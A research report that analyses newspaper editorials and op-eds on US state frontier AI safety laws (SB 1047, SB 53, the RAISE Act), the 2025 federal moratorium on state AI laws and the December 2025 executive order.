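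The praise was mostly for the agreed revisions. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, pointed out that these were not yet law. A late-December editorial that simply praised or condemned "the RAISE Act" could therefore be about the act with or without the revisions, and readers would need a detail such as the size of the fines to tell which.

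No editorial was found that took a side on the rewrite. The boards had little time to write one, because news of Hochul's draft came out on 11 December and she signed the bill eight days later. President Trump also signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, and a board that wanted to write about AI that week may well have chosen the order instead.

### The arguments on the opinion pages

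*The Buffalo News* published the op-ed on 14 November under the label "Another Voice," while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision. Bores wrote it with Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) started from the premise that public employees exist to keep people protected and healthy. They granted that AI was already helping to cure diseases and helping government workers do their jobs, but argued that unchecked AI created risks nobody should have to bear, and that the act would set common-sense rules for the most powerful systems. The union also called the article an op-ed when it republished it a week later as Spence and Bores (2025).

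That argument supports some regulation of AI, but it could support many other bills equally well. The choice of newspaper and co-author may have mattered more. Buffalo is Hochul's home city and far from Bores's Manhattan district, so the governor was the most likely audience. Having a union president as co-author also showed her that the bill had supporters outside AI policy.

The sponsor's article in Transformer makes a more specific case against the fear that regulation would drive companies away. New York imposed cybersecurity requirements on financial institutions in 2017. Two years later, the SHIELD Act required any business holding New Yorkers' information to protect it. Wall Street stayed in New York, even though both laws make companies set up a security program, document it and notify the authorities of breaches.

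The comparison works fairly well for the RAISE Act's safety plans and incident reports. It also suggests why an AI company would gain little by moving, since the SHIELD Act applies based on whose data a business holds, not where its offices are. But the comparison is weaker for the June text's ban on releasing dangerous models, because writing down a security program and reporting breaches is a much lighter duty than holding back a product. The article also argued that the earlier laws formalized what responsible companies were already doing. If that's also true of AI, the RAISE Act would require little change from those companies, and most of its benefit would come from its effect on less responsible ones.

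The *Times Union* op-ed, *New York needs balance in AI* by Marc Alessi, took the opposite side. Alessi wrote that the act would create new liabilities for start-ups and impose compliance costs on small and medium-sized businesses that use AI systems, and that promising projects would leave for more welcoming states. The Long Island business publication *Innovate LI* later republished the op-ed.

Much of this doesn't fit the bill that passed. The June text covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, so an ordinary start-up was exempt, and a small firm that only used someone else's chatbot wasn't a developer. Such a firm might have been affected indirectly if AI companies had raised prices or delayed products to comply, but that burden is much smaller than the one Alessi described.

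Alessi also cited Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the bill on which the RAISE Act was based, as a warning against freezing innovation. But the veto offers little support for Alessi's concern that the RAISE Act would burden small companies, because Newsom had complained that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models.

Two other New York papers, outside the five, ran op-eds against the bill. amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law* called it well-intentioned but misguided. The op-ed described New York as a rising center for AI, with strong universities, record investment in start-ups and Empire AI, the state's public-private research consortium. The amended law, which is about to take effect, exempts Empire AI and accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, so the op-ed's worry about research has less force against it than the worry about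 investment.

Logan Kolas made a different argument in *The Leader* after Newsom signed SB 53, when some New York policymakers were urging Hochul to follow. *NY's AI laws won’t work. We need a national framework* objected to both states' laws because they deal with the risk that AI will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kolas thought Congress should deal with such questions.

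This objection is harder to answer than Alessi's because it doesn't depend on a mistake about which companies the bill covers. The federal government does know far more about weapons than Albany does, and judging whether a model can help build one takes that knowledge. But requiring a company to publish its safety plan mostly doesn't. The objection is therefore stronger against the June text, under which a New York court might have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, than against SB 53 or the version Hochul finally agreed to. Kolas opposed SB 53 too, so copying it would not have answered the objection.

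Three of the four newspaper op-eds found opposed the bill, but four articles are too few to show a pattern, and they aren't evidence of what the papers' own editorial boards thought. The opponents were polite, and Hedger and Alessi both called the bill's intentions noble. They could have taken the word from common talking points, but people often say something kind about a bill before asking a governor to veto it, so they could also have chosen it independently.

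### Bores's run for Congress

Bores's campaign for Congress gave New York's boards a second occasion to write about the act. In October 2025, he entered the Democratic primary for the retiring Jerry Nadler's Manhattan seat. The next month, Leading the Future said it would oppose him. It is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By June 2026, it had raised over $100 million and become involved in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

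Fortune (2026) reported the day after the primary that the group had spent more than $7 million on advertisements attacking Bores, and that an opposing group connected to Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit aligned with one of the super PACs backing Bores, but said its money could not go toward federal elections.

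Bores lost to fellow state Assembly member Micah Lasher, 38.9% to 34.9%. Lasher had argued that Bores would be beholden to the AI interests supporting him. On election night, Lasher told both companies that he would not "be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

The result is poor evidence of voters' views on the RAISE Act. Fortune (2026) later noted that observers had expected Lasher to win and that he had also benefited from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. That contribution was larger than the reported spending against Bores. The candidates also differed little on policy, and when an interviewer asked Bores to name a disagreement with Lasher, he couldn't think of one. The spending against Bores may have been aimed partly at other politicians. A person quoted by Fortune described such campaigns as a way to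 help friends and hurt opponents, but also to send a signal to anyone else thinking of regulating AI.

We found no editorial from any of the five papers on Bores's candidacy, either endorsing a candidate or judging the AI industry's spending. If one turns up, it may not show what the board thought of the RAISE Act. A board could have endorsed Lasher for his experience and still admired the act, or condemned the spending without supporting the act, particularly if it disliked the money on both sides, as Lasher did.

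The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026) is a transcript of five journalists' interview with Bores on 7 May 2026. Despite its name, the board is a panel that publishes on the newsletter platform Substack and does not belong to any newspaper, so the interview does not show any newspaper's position on the RAISE Act.

### Chicago's papers and SB 315

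The searches did not cover Chicago's newspapers, so it is unknown whether the *Chicago Tribune* or the *Chicago Sun-Times* published an editorial on Illinois's SB 315. Their views would be a useful comparison because the Illinois law requires a yearly outside audit. A board could favor making AI companies publish their safety plans but object to making them pay an auditor to check whether they follow those plans.

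## What did national and financial papers say about the state bills?

Editorials relevant to the state bills were found in only two of seven national and financial publications. The *Financial Times* commented on Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in autumn 2024, and Bloomberg questioned in December 2025 whether states should regulate AI. No editorial on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act was found in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times*, *The Economist* or *USA Today*.

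### The *Financial Times* on the veto

No copy of the *Financial Times* editorial was found, but two letters written in reply quote it. Hodan Omaar wrote one for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, and the other came from the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws. The think tank posted its summary of Omaar's letter on 10 October 2024, so the editorial must have appeared within eleven days of the veto.

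Omaar (2024), in *California Legislators Not Equipped to Rework AI Law*, agreed with the board that getting AI regulation right was worth the effort, but rejected its suggestion that lawmakers "rework and clarify vague rules." The Center for AI Policy (2024), in *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times*, quoted the board as preferring safety rules to be "hashed out and enacted at a federal level" and objected to a call to "rework the proposed rules."

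The board evidently wanted some safety rules, thought the ones in SB 1047 were too vague, and would have preferred Congress to write them. It probably accepted Newsom's veto, since it wanted the rules reworked. But none of the quoted words are about his decision, and the board could have thought the bill flawed and still criticized him for rejecting it without offering a replacement.

Its preference for federal rules is also weaker evidence of opposition than it may seem. The Los Angeles Times board had expressed much the same preference in August but endorsed SB 1047 as a backstop until Congress acted. The *Financial Times* board may not have wanted California to stay out of the subject either. Omaar replied that California's legislators were not equipped to rework the law, which suggests that the board had asked them to try.

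If so, the Center for AI Policy's main argument may have been a response to a claim the board never made. The center agreed that federal rules would be better, but replied that election-year politics had stalled Congress and states needed to act without waiting. It wrote this on 15 October, only three weeks before the election, so election-year politics would soon stop being an excuse for inaction. Still, its pessimism about Congress proved justified. Nearly two years later, Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted that Congress still had not enacted a comprehensive framework for regulating AI.

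The center also argued against limiting regulation to "high-risk environments," but it is unclear whether the board had proposed this. The phrase appears in Newsom's veto message, and Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a future bill to focus only on AI used in such settings. The board may have endorsed his idea or only reported it, or the center may have been answering Newsom directly.

The center's reason was that advanced AI is a general-purpose tool. A model designed to translate documents, it wrote, could end up controlling the power grid, weapons systems or stock markets. This is a poor example, because a utility that connected a translation model to the grid would be deploying it in a high-risk environment, so a rule about such environments would apply. A better example would be an ordinary chatbot that helps someone plan a biological attack.

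The center thought the rules needed no reworking and that legislators should pass them quickly. Omaar also opposed the recommendation, but thought that adjusting the bill's metrics, adding safeguards, redefining its terms or any other reworking would not be enough, because legislators did not know how harms from AI would arise and develop in the real world.

That is a serious objection to a law that requires courts to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. But it applies to Congress as much as to California, and it supports a transparency law better than it supports having no law. If legislators lack information about AI's dangers, they can require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, as SB 53 did a year later.

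### Three objections to the bills

Editorials and other commentary on the state bills can easily treat three separate objections as one: that AI needs no new rules, that rules should apply to uses of AI instead of to models, and that states should not write them. A board could hold any of these without the others. For example, a board that objected only to states writing the rules could want Congress to pass SB 1047 word for word. One that objected only to regulating models could want California to write many rules on how hospitals, banks and power companies use AI.

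Newsom's veto message, which the blog thezvi reproduced in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, shows that someone could oppose the bill without opposing state AI rules in general. Newsom objected to regulating models regardless of how they are used, but he accepted that AI needed new rules and that California could write them, even where national security was involved.

A signed article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took almost the opposite position on the state's role. It asked how state legislators like Wiener, who lack access to classified intelligence, could weigh safety against the risk of holding back an industry crucial to geopolitics. It also argued that developers can justify the enormous cost of computing infrastructure only by serving as many customers as possible, and that differing state laws would make this harder. The article left open whether a national strategy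 should regulate models, illicit uses or both.

The *Lawfare* article makes a good point about intelligence, and Newsom partly conceded it in his message. He wrote that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was developing guidance on national security risks, and he cited its work as an example of the expertise that should inform policy. But a state can use federal guidance when writing its own law, so needing federal expertise doesn't mean that only Congress should legislate.

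Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi and supported SB 1047, argued that regulating uses of AI would lead to heavier regulation, though people often take the call for it as a call for lighter regulation. Mowshowitz wrote that a developer would have satisfied SB 1047 once it had dealt with whether its model was safe to release. Rules on uses would instead give every company deploying AI an expanding list of things its systems must and must not do, much as the European Union's AI Act does. Mowshowitz cited a warning from Dean Ball, another commentator, who pointed to an existing California requirement that would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI.

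The burden of such rules would depend on how many uses they cover. A law about AI in power grids alone could be narrower than SB 1047. Mowshowitz's other argument is harder to answer. He says that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't control what anyone does with the model, and that a foreign government or terrorist group will not obey a rule against dangerous uses. Only a rule that applies before release can help in that case.

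The *Financial Times* board preferred federal to state rules, but there is no sign that it opposed new rules altogether. According to Omaar's letter, the board thought AI regulation was worth getting right. It is unclear whether the board shared Newsom's objection to regulating models. Its complaint about vague rules is separate from all three objections, because legislators could fix the drafting without changing what the bill regulated or leaving the job to Congress.

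### Bloomberg's "single rule book"

The objection to state regulation is much more prominent in Bloomberg's editorial *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow*, published on 4 December 2025. It begins with the industry's success, noting that AI had attracted about $150 billion in private investment as of the previous year and that Goldman Sachs Research estimated generative AI could add $7 trillion to global output over a decade. The board then asked whether it was wise "to put 50 different US statehouses in charge of regulating the AI revolution." It warned that this was already gradually happening, as state lawmakers had introduced some 600 AI-related bills in 2024 and more in 2025.

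Bloomberg called for a single set of rules in its headline, so it should not be counted as an opponent of all AI regulation. The editorial's opening does not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and its count of bills includes AI legislation of every kind. This suggests that the board disliked state regulation in general, but doesn't show what it thought of either law's requirements. The board could have considered SB 53 sensible and still wanted Congress to enact it nationally.

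The industry's success is not a strong argument against the state bills. SB 53 had not yet taken effect and the RAISE Act was still awaiting Hochul's decision, so investment figures from 2024 could not show whether either would do damage. The figures do show how much could be lost if a bad law slowed the industry, which is a reason for any legislature, including Congress, to be careful.

The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden on companies, because many bills never become law and most of those that do have nothing to do with frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that only a few of the many state AI bills dealt with potentially catastrophic risks, and that SB 53 was the first of these to become law. It was still the only one when Bloomberg's editorial appeared, so frontier developers did not face conflicting state laws on catastrophic risk.

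A month before Newsom signed SB 53, another analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had found that the "much-feared chaos of conflicting state regulations" had not materialized. Most states had regulated particular uses of AI in areas where they traditionally have authority. A few were debating rules for developers, but these largely concerned transparency. The main exception was Colorado, which had passed a law with extensive requirements for developers. Other states had declined to copy it, and Colorado's leaders were considering changing it before it took effect.

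The same analysis concluded that the case for federal regulation was strongest for the development of AI models, because this is a national industry and the federal government was building unique expertise in it. That reasoning supports the position of Bloomberg's board better than its count of bills does. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate model development, so the board's argument is most persuasive for these two laws. It is much less persuasive for the hundreds of other bills the board counted, many of which would govern how schools, employers or insurers in one state use AI.

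Five days after the editorial, Hochul proposed rewriting the RAISE Act to match SB 53 closely, Axios reported. Her proposal complicated the choice between one federal rule book and fifty state ones, because it showed that states can reduce the differences between their laws by copying one another, without Congress. Three similar state laws are much easier for a company to comply with than fifty unrelated ones, though they offer less certainty than a federal statute would. Any state can later amend its law, and Illinois added an audit requirement that the other two states lack.

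### Papers for which no editorial was found

Several searches turned up no *Wall Street Journal* editorial on the three bills. The closest was *Gavin Newsom Wants an AI New Deal* (2026), which a blog excerpted on 7 June 2026. The editorial attacked the governor's ideas for helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. The board argued that employers will hire fewer people, especially the young and inexperienced, if it is hard to lay them off, and cited France's youth unemployment rate of more than 20%. It added that people will stay home if they can make nearly as much unemployed as working.

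Those arguments are about wage replacement and job protection, and they don't apply to a law about biological weapons or safety plans. The board's skepticism of Newsom's economic policies isn't enough to show that it opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, since mandated transparency has found support even at the free-market American Enterprise Institute. But the editorial shows that the *Journal*'s board was interested in how Newsom handled AI. This makes it more likely that the board wrote something about the bills that the searches missed, particularly since the paper's archive is behind a paywall.

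The *Washington Post*'s position is just as uncertain. The veto coverage that Greenhut cited appears to have been news reporting. A news report can call a veto a victory for technology companies because they got what they wanted, whether or not the paper's editorial board approved.

*The Economist* states its own positions in articles it calls leaders, and no leader on any of the three bills was found. It publishes nearly all its articles without bylines, so an unsigned article about SB 1047 is not necessarily an editorial.

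The searches did not cover *The New York Times* or *USA Today*, so their positions are unknown. The *Times* is the larger gap because it is a national paper based in New York, where the RAISE Act was being debated. An editorial in the *Times* would have reached both Hochul and the members of Congress who were considering whether to override her.

### Whether any board changed its mind

SB 53 gave boards that had disliked SB 1047 a reason to reconsider, because it traded away the liability provisions, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. But no national or financial publication was found with editorials on both bills, so no change of verdict can be shown. The *Financial Times* editorial is about SB 1047 and Bloomberg's dates from after SB 53 became law, so the difference between the two boards does not show a shift in opinion over time.

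The *Financial Times* board had more reason than Bloomberg's to welcome the new approach. It had complained of vague rules, and a requirement to publish a safety plan is easier to understand and follow than a duty to take reasonable care with a new technology. SB 53 also partly met the board's preference for federal rules. Morrison Foerster noted that the law lets developers satisfy certain state obligations by complying with equivalent federal standards. But if the board also shared Newsom's objection to regulating models, SB 53 would not have resolved that objection, because the law still identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

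Bloomberg's objection would be much harder for a state to meet, because the board did not want the fifty statehouses in charge. California could not resolve that by making its law clearer or lighter. Only Congress could provide the single rule book, and the editorial's headline leaves open what should happen to the states' laws until it does.

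## What did editorial boards say about the ten-year moratorium of 2025?

Searches found two newspaper editorials on Congress's 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws for ten years, and both opposed the ban, for different reasons. The Seattle Times' *US Senate should strike AI regulation ban from budget bill* (2025) defended state laws on deepfakes and election advertisements and did not discuss catastrophic risk. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette board believed AI posed a real danger to civilization and wanted states to be free to try out rules. The searches found no editorial in favor of the ban, but they were too limited to show that nobody wrote one.

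### The clause in the budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added the moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states and localities from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* that the clause surprised people who follow the tech industry and outraged state governments. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the House text exempted laws that apply generally, not just to AI, and laws meant to help AI spread. *Danger Lurks Within the Mega Bill* (2025), an anonymous blog's copy of a South Carolina opinion column, lists another exception for laws that carry a criminal penalty.

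The state frontier AI bills fit none of these exceptions, because they single out AI developers, impose new duties on them and rely on civil penalties. The moratorium would have applied to both the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed only that June, and SB 53, which was still moving through California's legislature. Hung (2026) pointed out in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the clause ruled out new state laws as well as existing ones, whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule, and put no federal oversight in their place.

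The Senate needed a different version of the moratorium because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who led the effort, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) explained in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* that a state would have to comply with the moratorium to receive a share of $500 million for AI projects.

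Commentators disagreed about how much else a state could lose. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, thought Cruz's wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband program at risk, 85 times the new money. Cochrane and Fitzhenry, writing for a conservative news site, also warned that the Commerce Department could take back broadband funds it had already promised. The Carnegie Endowment described the Senate version more mildly, as an offer of federal funds in exchange for a voluntary pause.

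Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the moratorium's leading critics, negotiated a compromise with Cruz at the end of June. It cut the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including children's online safety laws. Advocacy groups denounced the exemptions as hollow, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. According to a post by the privacy group EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the Senate voted 99–1 at around 4:30 a.m. on 1 July for an amendment removing the moratorium. Blackburn sponsored the amendment with the Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Maine Republican Susan Collins.

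Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, named Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, and concluded that a separate bill to do the same thing would have no chance of passing. If Tillis was the only one, Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. The count shows that by that morning the moratorium could no longer survive, but it probably overstates how many senators disliked the idea.

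### The attorneys general's letter

Much of the public argument against the moratorium drew on a letter that 40 attorneys general of both parties sent to congressional leaders. South Carolina's Republican attorney general, Alan Wilson, announced in a press release of 16 May, *Attorney General Alan Wilson fights back federal proposal to strip states* (2025), that he had joined them. He complained that Congress was tying states' hands without offering real solutions.

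According to excerpts in *Danger Lurks*, the letter warned that the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws and destroy reasonable efforts "to prevent known harms associated with AI." A signed op-ed on Fox News quoted another passage, which praised carefully tailored laws against "specific harms." Newsom had used similar language about "specific, known risks" when he vetoed SB 1047. An attorney general who signed the letter, or an editorial board that cited it, could therefore still have thought that a law against hypothetical catastrophes was a bad idea.

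### *The Seattle Times*

The Seattle board had written its editorial by 24 June, when the Massachusetts daily reprinted it. The Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania daily, ran the same text as *U.S. Senate should strike AI regulation ban from budget bill*, so neither reprint counts as a separate editorial.

The board began with the alliance between Cantwell and Blackburn, which it presented as a rare case of bipartisanship. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the two senators had held a press briefing on 18 June with the attorneys general of their states. The alliance is some evidence that the objections went beyond party loyalty, but it doesn't show that they were right. It was also less solid than the editorial suggested, since within a week of the reprint Blackburn had agreed to a five-year moratorium and then changed her mind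 again.

The board also cited the opposition of the 40 attorneys general. It quoted Washington Attorney General Nick Brown, who argued that if the federal government was "taking a back seat on AI," it should not stop states from protecting their citizens. This is the best argument in the editorial, and it would hold even if Washington state's own laws were mediocre. It is close to the *Los Angeles Times* board's view of SB 1047 as a backstop until Congress acted.

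In 2023 Washington required political campaigns to disclose when AI had altered a candidate's image or voice. In 2024 it made it a crime to create, possess or distribute fabricated sexual images of minors, and in 2025 it banned the deliberate use of a "forged digital likeness" to deceive. The board implied that all three laws were in danger, but the House text exempted laws with criminal penalties. Unless the Senate dropped that exemption, the 2024 law was probably safe, and the 2025 law may have been too, depending on how the state punished violations. The 2023 law is a better example of a law at risk because it works by letting victims sue, as the board had explained a year earlier.

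The board also warned about the $1.2 billion in federal broadband money allocated to Washington state to help 214,000 residents with inadequate connections. The worry was reasonable, since critics on both left and right read the Senate text as a threat to funds already promised. But the objection applies to how Cruz wanted to enforce the moratorium, and not to the House version, which placed no condition on broadband money.

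The board did not explain why anyone wanted the moratorium. It did not mention that companies complained about a patchwork of state laws, or discuss whether the complaint was fair.

The board also did not discuss catastrophic risk. It came closest when it quoted Cindy Ryu, a Democratic state representative, who said that companies shouldn't want legislators to wait "until someone dies because of a lack of AI regulation." A single death, however, is far below the thresholds in the frontier bills.

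The board may have omitted such risks because no state had a frontier safety law in force in June 2025, not because it dismissed them. A board listing the laws that Congress might override would naturally list those on deepfakes. The board had touched on the larger danger in The Seattle Times' *Washington state must regulate AI swiftly* (2024), when it asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to name the hazards of AI. The first was "uncontrolled self-improvement," with humans losing control. The board compared this to science fiction and moved on to deepfakes, privacy, copyright and hiring discrimination, which it called pressing. It also asked Congress to legislate, so it wanted both state and federal rules.

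The Seattle board's choice of examples would have mattered if the Blackburn-Cruz compromise had survived. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* listed the exemptions as unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity, which protect a person's likeness. On paper, these exemptions covered much of what the board was defending, but they would not have protected the RAISE Act or SB 53.

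Opponents replied that the exemptions would fail in practice. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes a coalition of more than 130 organizations, which pointed out that an exempt law still could not place an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. The coalition argued that AI laws burden AI systems by design, so companies could challenge nearly any of them in court. No editorial on the five-year version was found, and boards had barely a day to write one.

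### The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*

The Pittsburgh board opposed the moratorium in its editorial urging caution on AI. It was "particularly troubled" by the ban on state regulation. It understood the "annoyance" that a patchwork of state laws would cause AI companies, but thought that "completely neutering states is not the answer." The copy in the *Hawaii Tribune-Herald* is undated, but the board mentioned the House's narrow approval of the bill and not the Senate's vote, so it must have been writing between late May and 1 July.

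The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's editorial otherwise had almost nothing in common with Seattle's, and did not mention Cantwell, Blackburn, the attorneys general, deepfakes or broadband. The board thought the dangers of AI would probably outweigh the benefits, and called for strict safety standards and "generous use of government regulatory power." It quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and agreed that "the civilizational risks are real."

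The board then turned to concerns it considered more immediate. It said that AI companies had trained their models on the work of writers they had not paid, that students were handing over their thinking to unreliable machines, and that data centers would make it impossible to avoid burning more fossil fuel. The board acknowledged the risk of extinction but spent most of its space on other harms. Still, it opposed the moratorium because of "the risks of AI" in general, and catastrophe was among the risks it had described.

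Its main argument was that states are "laboratories of democracy," where legislators can test a policy on a small scale before the country adopts it. This works well for a law on AI in classrooms, since a few years of results would show whether it helped, but less well for a law meant to prevent catastrophe. If California requires safety plans and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the plans prevented one. States can still find out some useful things, such as what compliance costs and whether officials learn anything new from incident reports, but a ten-year ban would have prevented that too.

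The board also assumed that national rules would eventually follow. It objected to "completely" neutering the states, so it could still support a federal law that overrides some state rules and supplies its own. Because the editorial named no state bill, it does not count as support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The Pittsburgh board wanted the city to become a center for AI research and development. It also asked local AI leaders to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement and make binding commitments on safety and ethics.

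### Other papers

Two editorials are too few to show what American boards thought. Searches by name for *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, Bloomberg, *The Orange County Register*, the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*, the *Deseret News*, *The Post and Courier* of Charleston, the *Times Union* and *Newsday* found no editorial on preemption from May to October 2025. Other papers, including *The New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, were not searched by name. No editorial from a California or New York paper turned up for those months.

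Papers in Republican-led states published opinion articles against the moratorium. On 27 May, Deseret News (2025) in Utah ran one that urged members of Congress of both parties to strip the clause from the bill. It approvingly quoted a director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, on the harm to workers and children. There is no sign that the paper's board wrote it. The column that *Danger Lurks* copied is written in the first person singular, so it too is poor evidence of any board's view. It made much the same case as Seattle's, citing the attorneys general's letter, a new state law on AI-generated sexual images, and a pending bill on campaign material. The columnist added that South Carolina's Republican Senate president had called the ban draconian.

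Such articles suggest that opposing the moratorium was not a fringe position in conservative states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* likewise found the Senate's reversal notable for being bipartisan. None of this shows whether the *Deseret News* or *Post and Courier* boards would have supported the moratorium.

National outlets published signed pieces on both sides. The Washington Post ran an op-ed against the moratorium by outside researchers, who objected that it would stop states from enforcing even their existing laws. The Washington Examiner's *An important new AI battle is just beginning* (2025), published three days after the vote, called the moratorium's removal a mistake that would harm consumers and businesses, and asked Congress for a federal AI plan. It ran in the outlet's "Restoring America" section and does not appear to be an editorial.

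NewsGuild-CWA (2025), a union of journalists and media workers, wrote to senators on 26 June to oppose the moratorium, while stressing that its members use AI in their work. The union represents employees, not publishers or editorial boards.

### The case for the moratorium

Bloomberg's board came closest to arguing for the moratorium, but only in December 2025, five months after the moratorium failed. It questioned whether 50 statehouses should regulate AI and called for a single rule book. Its argument supports taking regulation away from the states, as the moratorium would have done, but the moratorium included no such rule book.

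Think tanks made a fuller case for the moratorium at the time. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) argued that legislators regretted having been slow to regulate social media and were now overcompensating. States had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, at what the article called breakneck speed, and it raised concerns about their quality. This argument directly countered the *Los Angeles Times* board, which had cited the same regret as a reason to pass SB 1047. Supporters also believed that a freeze would help the United States compete with China and protect a national industry from hasty laws while Congress worked out better ones.

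The moratorium clause was flawed because it did not require Congress to work out a federal policy. Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that he wanted "one federal framework that is light touch," but the bill did not include even that. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, agreed with supporters that differing state laws were a problem but objected that the ban would halt the state experiments that lead to smarter policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Amodei wrote that without a plan for a federal response, states could not act and there would be "no national policy as a backstop."

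A moratorium might have made a federal law less likely. Companies that face several state laws have a reason to ask Congress for one standard, and the moratorium would have removed most of that reason. Supporters could have met this objection by making the ban expire after a year or two unless Congress passed a standard. The compromise only shortened it to five years, still nearly twice the time between ChatGPT's release and the Senate vote. Congress could also have extended the ban, as it did with the internet tax moratorium.

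## How did editorial boards respond to the executive order and the federal bills that followed?

Searches found three editorials from December 2025, when Congress dropped a second attempt to block state AI laws and President Trump signed an executive order against them. All three boards saw fifty separate AI laws as a problem, but they disagreed about what states should do until Congress acts. Bloomberg's board wanted a single set of rules, the *Denver Gazette* board wanted Colorado to shelve its AI law at once, and a Washington State board argued that the states had to lead. The searches found no editorial on the main federal bill of 2026. They did find one, published during the public alarm of that autumn, that called on Congress to regulate AI, but no evidence that any board had changed its mind.

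### The defense bill

Supporters of preemption tried again less than five months after the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress nearly always passes it, so members who dislike one clause have a strong reason to vote for the whole bill. Bullock (2025) reported in *AI Federalism* that congressional Republicans began the attempt on 20 November. The clause's text was still not public when the article appeared four days later, but Bullock thought the last-minute approach might mean that the clause would resemble the moratorium.

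Outside the budget process, a revived version would need 60 Senate votes, and therefore support from both parties, according to the Center for American Progress. The attempt failed in early December, about a week before Trump signed his order, according to CalMatters' *Trump’s new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard*.

Because of the secrecy, an editorial board that wanted one national standard could not know in late November whether the clause contained one.

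### Two editorials from early December

Bloomberg's editorial of 4 December expressed doubts about putting 50 statehouses in charge of AI. Five days later, The Daily World, a small daily in Aberdeen, Washington, published nearly the opposite conclusion in *States wise to urge cautious approach to AI* (2025).

It is unclear which paper wrote the second editorial. *The Daily World* credited nobody else, but the dates suggest a reprint. According to the editorial, Trump had "in the past week" signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. He signed it on 24 November, 15 days before *The Daily World* ran the editorial. The editorial was probably written around the start of December, perhaps for another Washington paper. It counts as one editorial from Washington State, but not yet as the settled view of *The Daily World*.

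The board conceded Bloomberg's main point, calling differing laws in 50 states "neither productive nor efficient." But it argued that states had to take the lead because Congress was reluctant to agree on anything and AI would otherwise go unregulated. That concession makes the argument more persuasive than the one in *The Seattle Times*' June editorial, which did not mention the drawbacks of differing laws.

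"Unregulated" is an exaggeration, since laws against fraud, discrimination and negligence apply to AI companies even in states without AI laws. The word is more accurate for catastrophic risk, because no federal statute required developers to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents.

The board relied heavily on a new letter to congressional leaders, in which 36 attorneys general of both parties opposed a moratorium. Forty had signed a similar letter in May that stressed known harms. The new letter warned of "tidal waves" in public safety, national security, the economy and health. Its signers also offered to work with Congress on "a substantive effort," which suggests that many of them would accept a federal law if it were substantive.

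The editorial quoted Idaho's Republican attorney general, Raúl Labrador, who promised never to support the federal government telling a state how it may protect its citizens within the Constitution. That principle would rule out even an excellent national standard, but the board's own argument would not, because it defended state laws only on the ground that Congress had failed to act.

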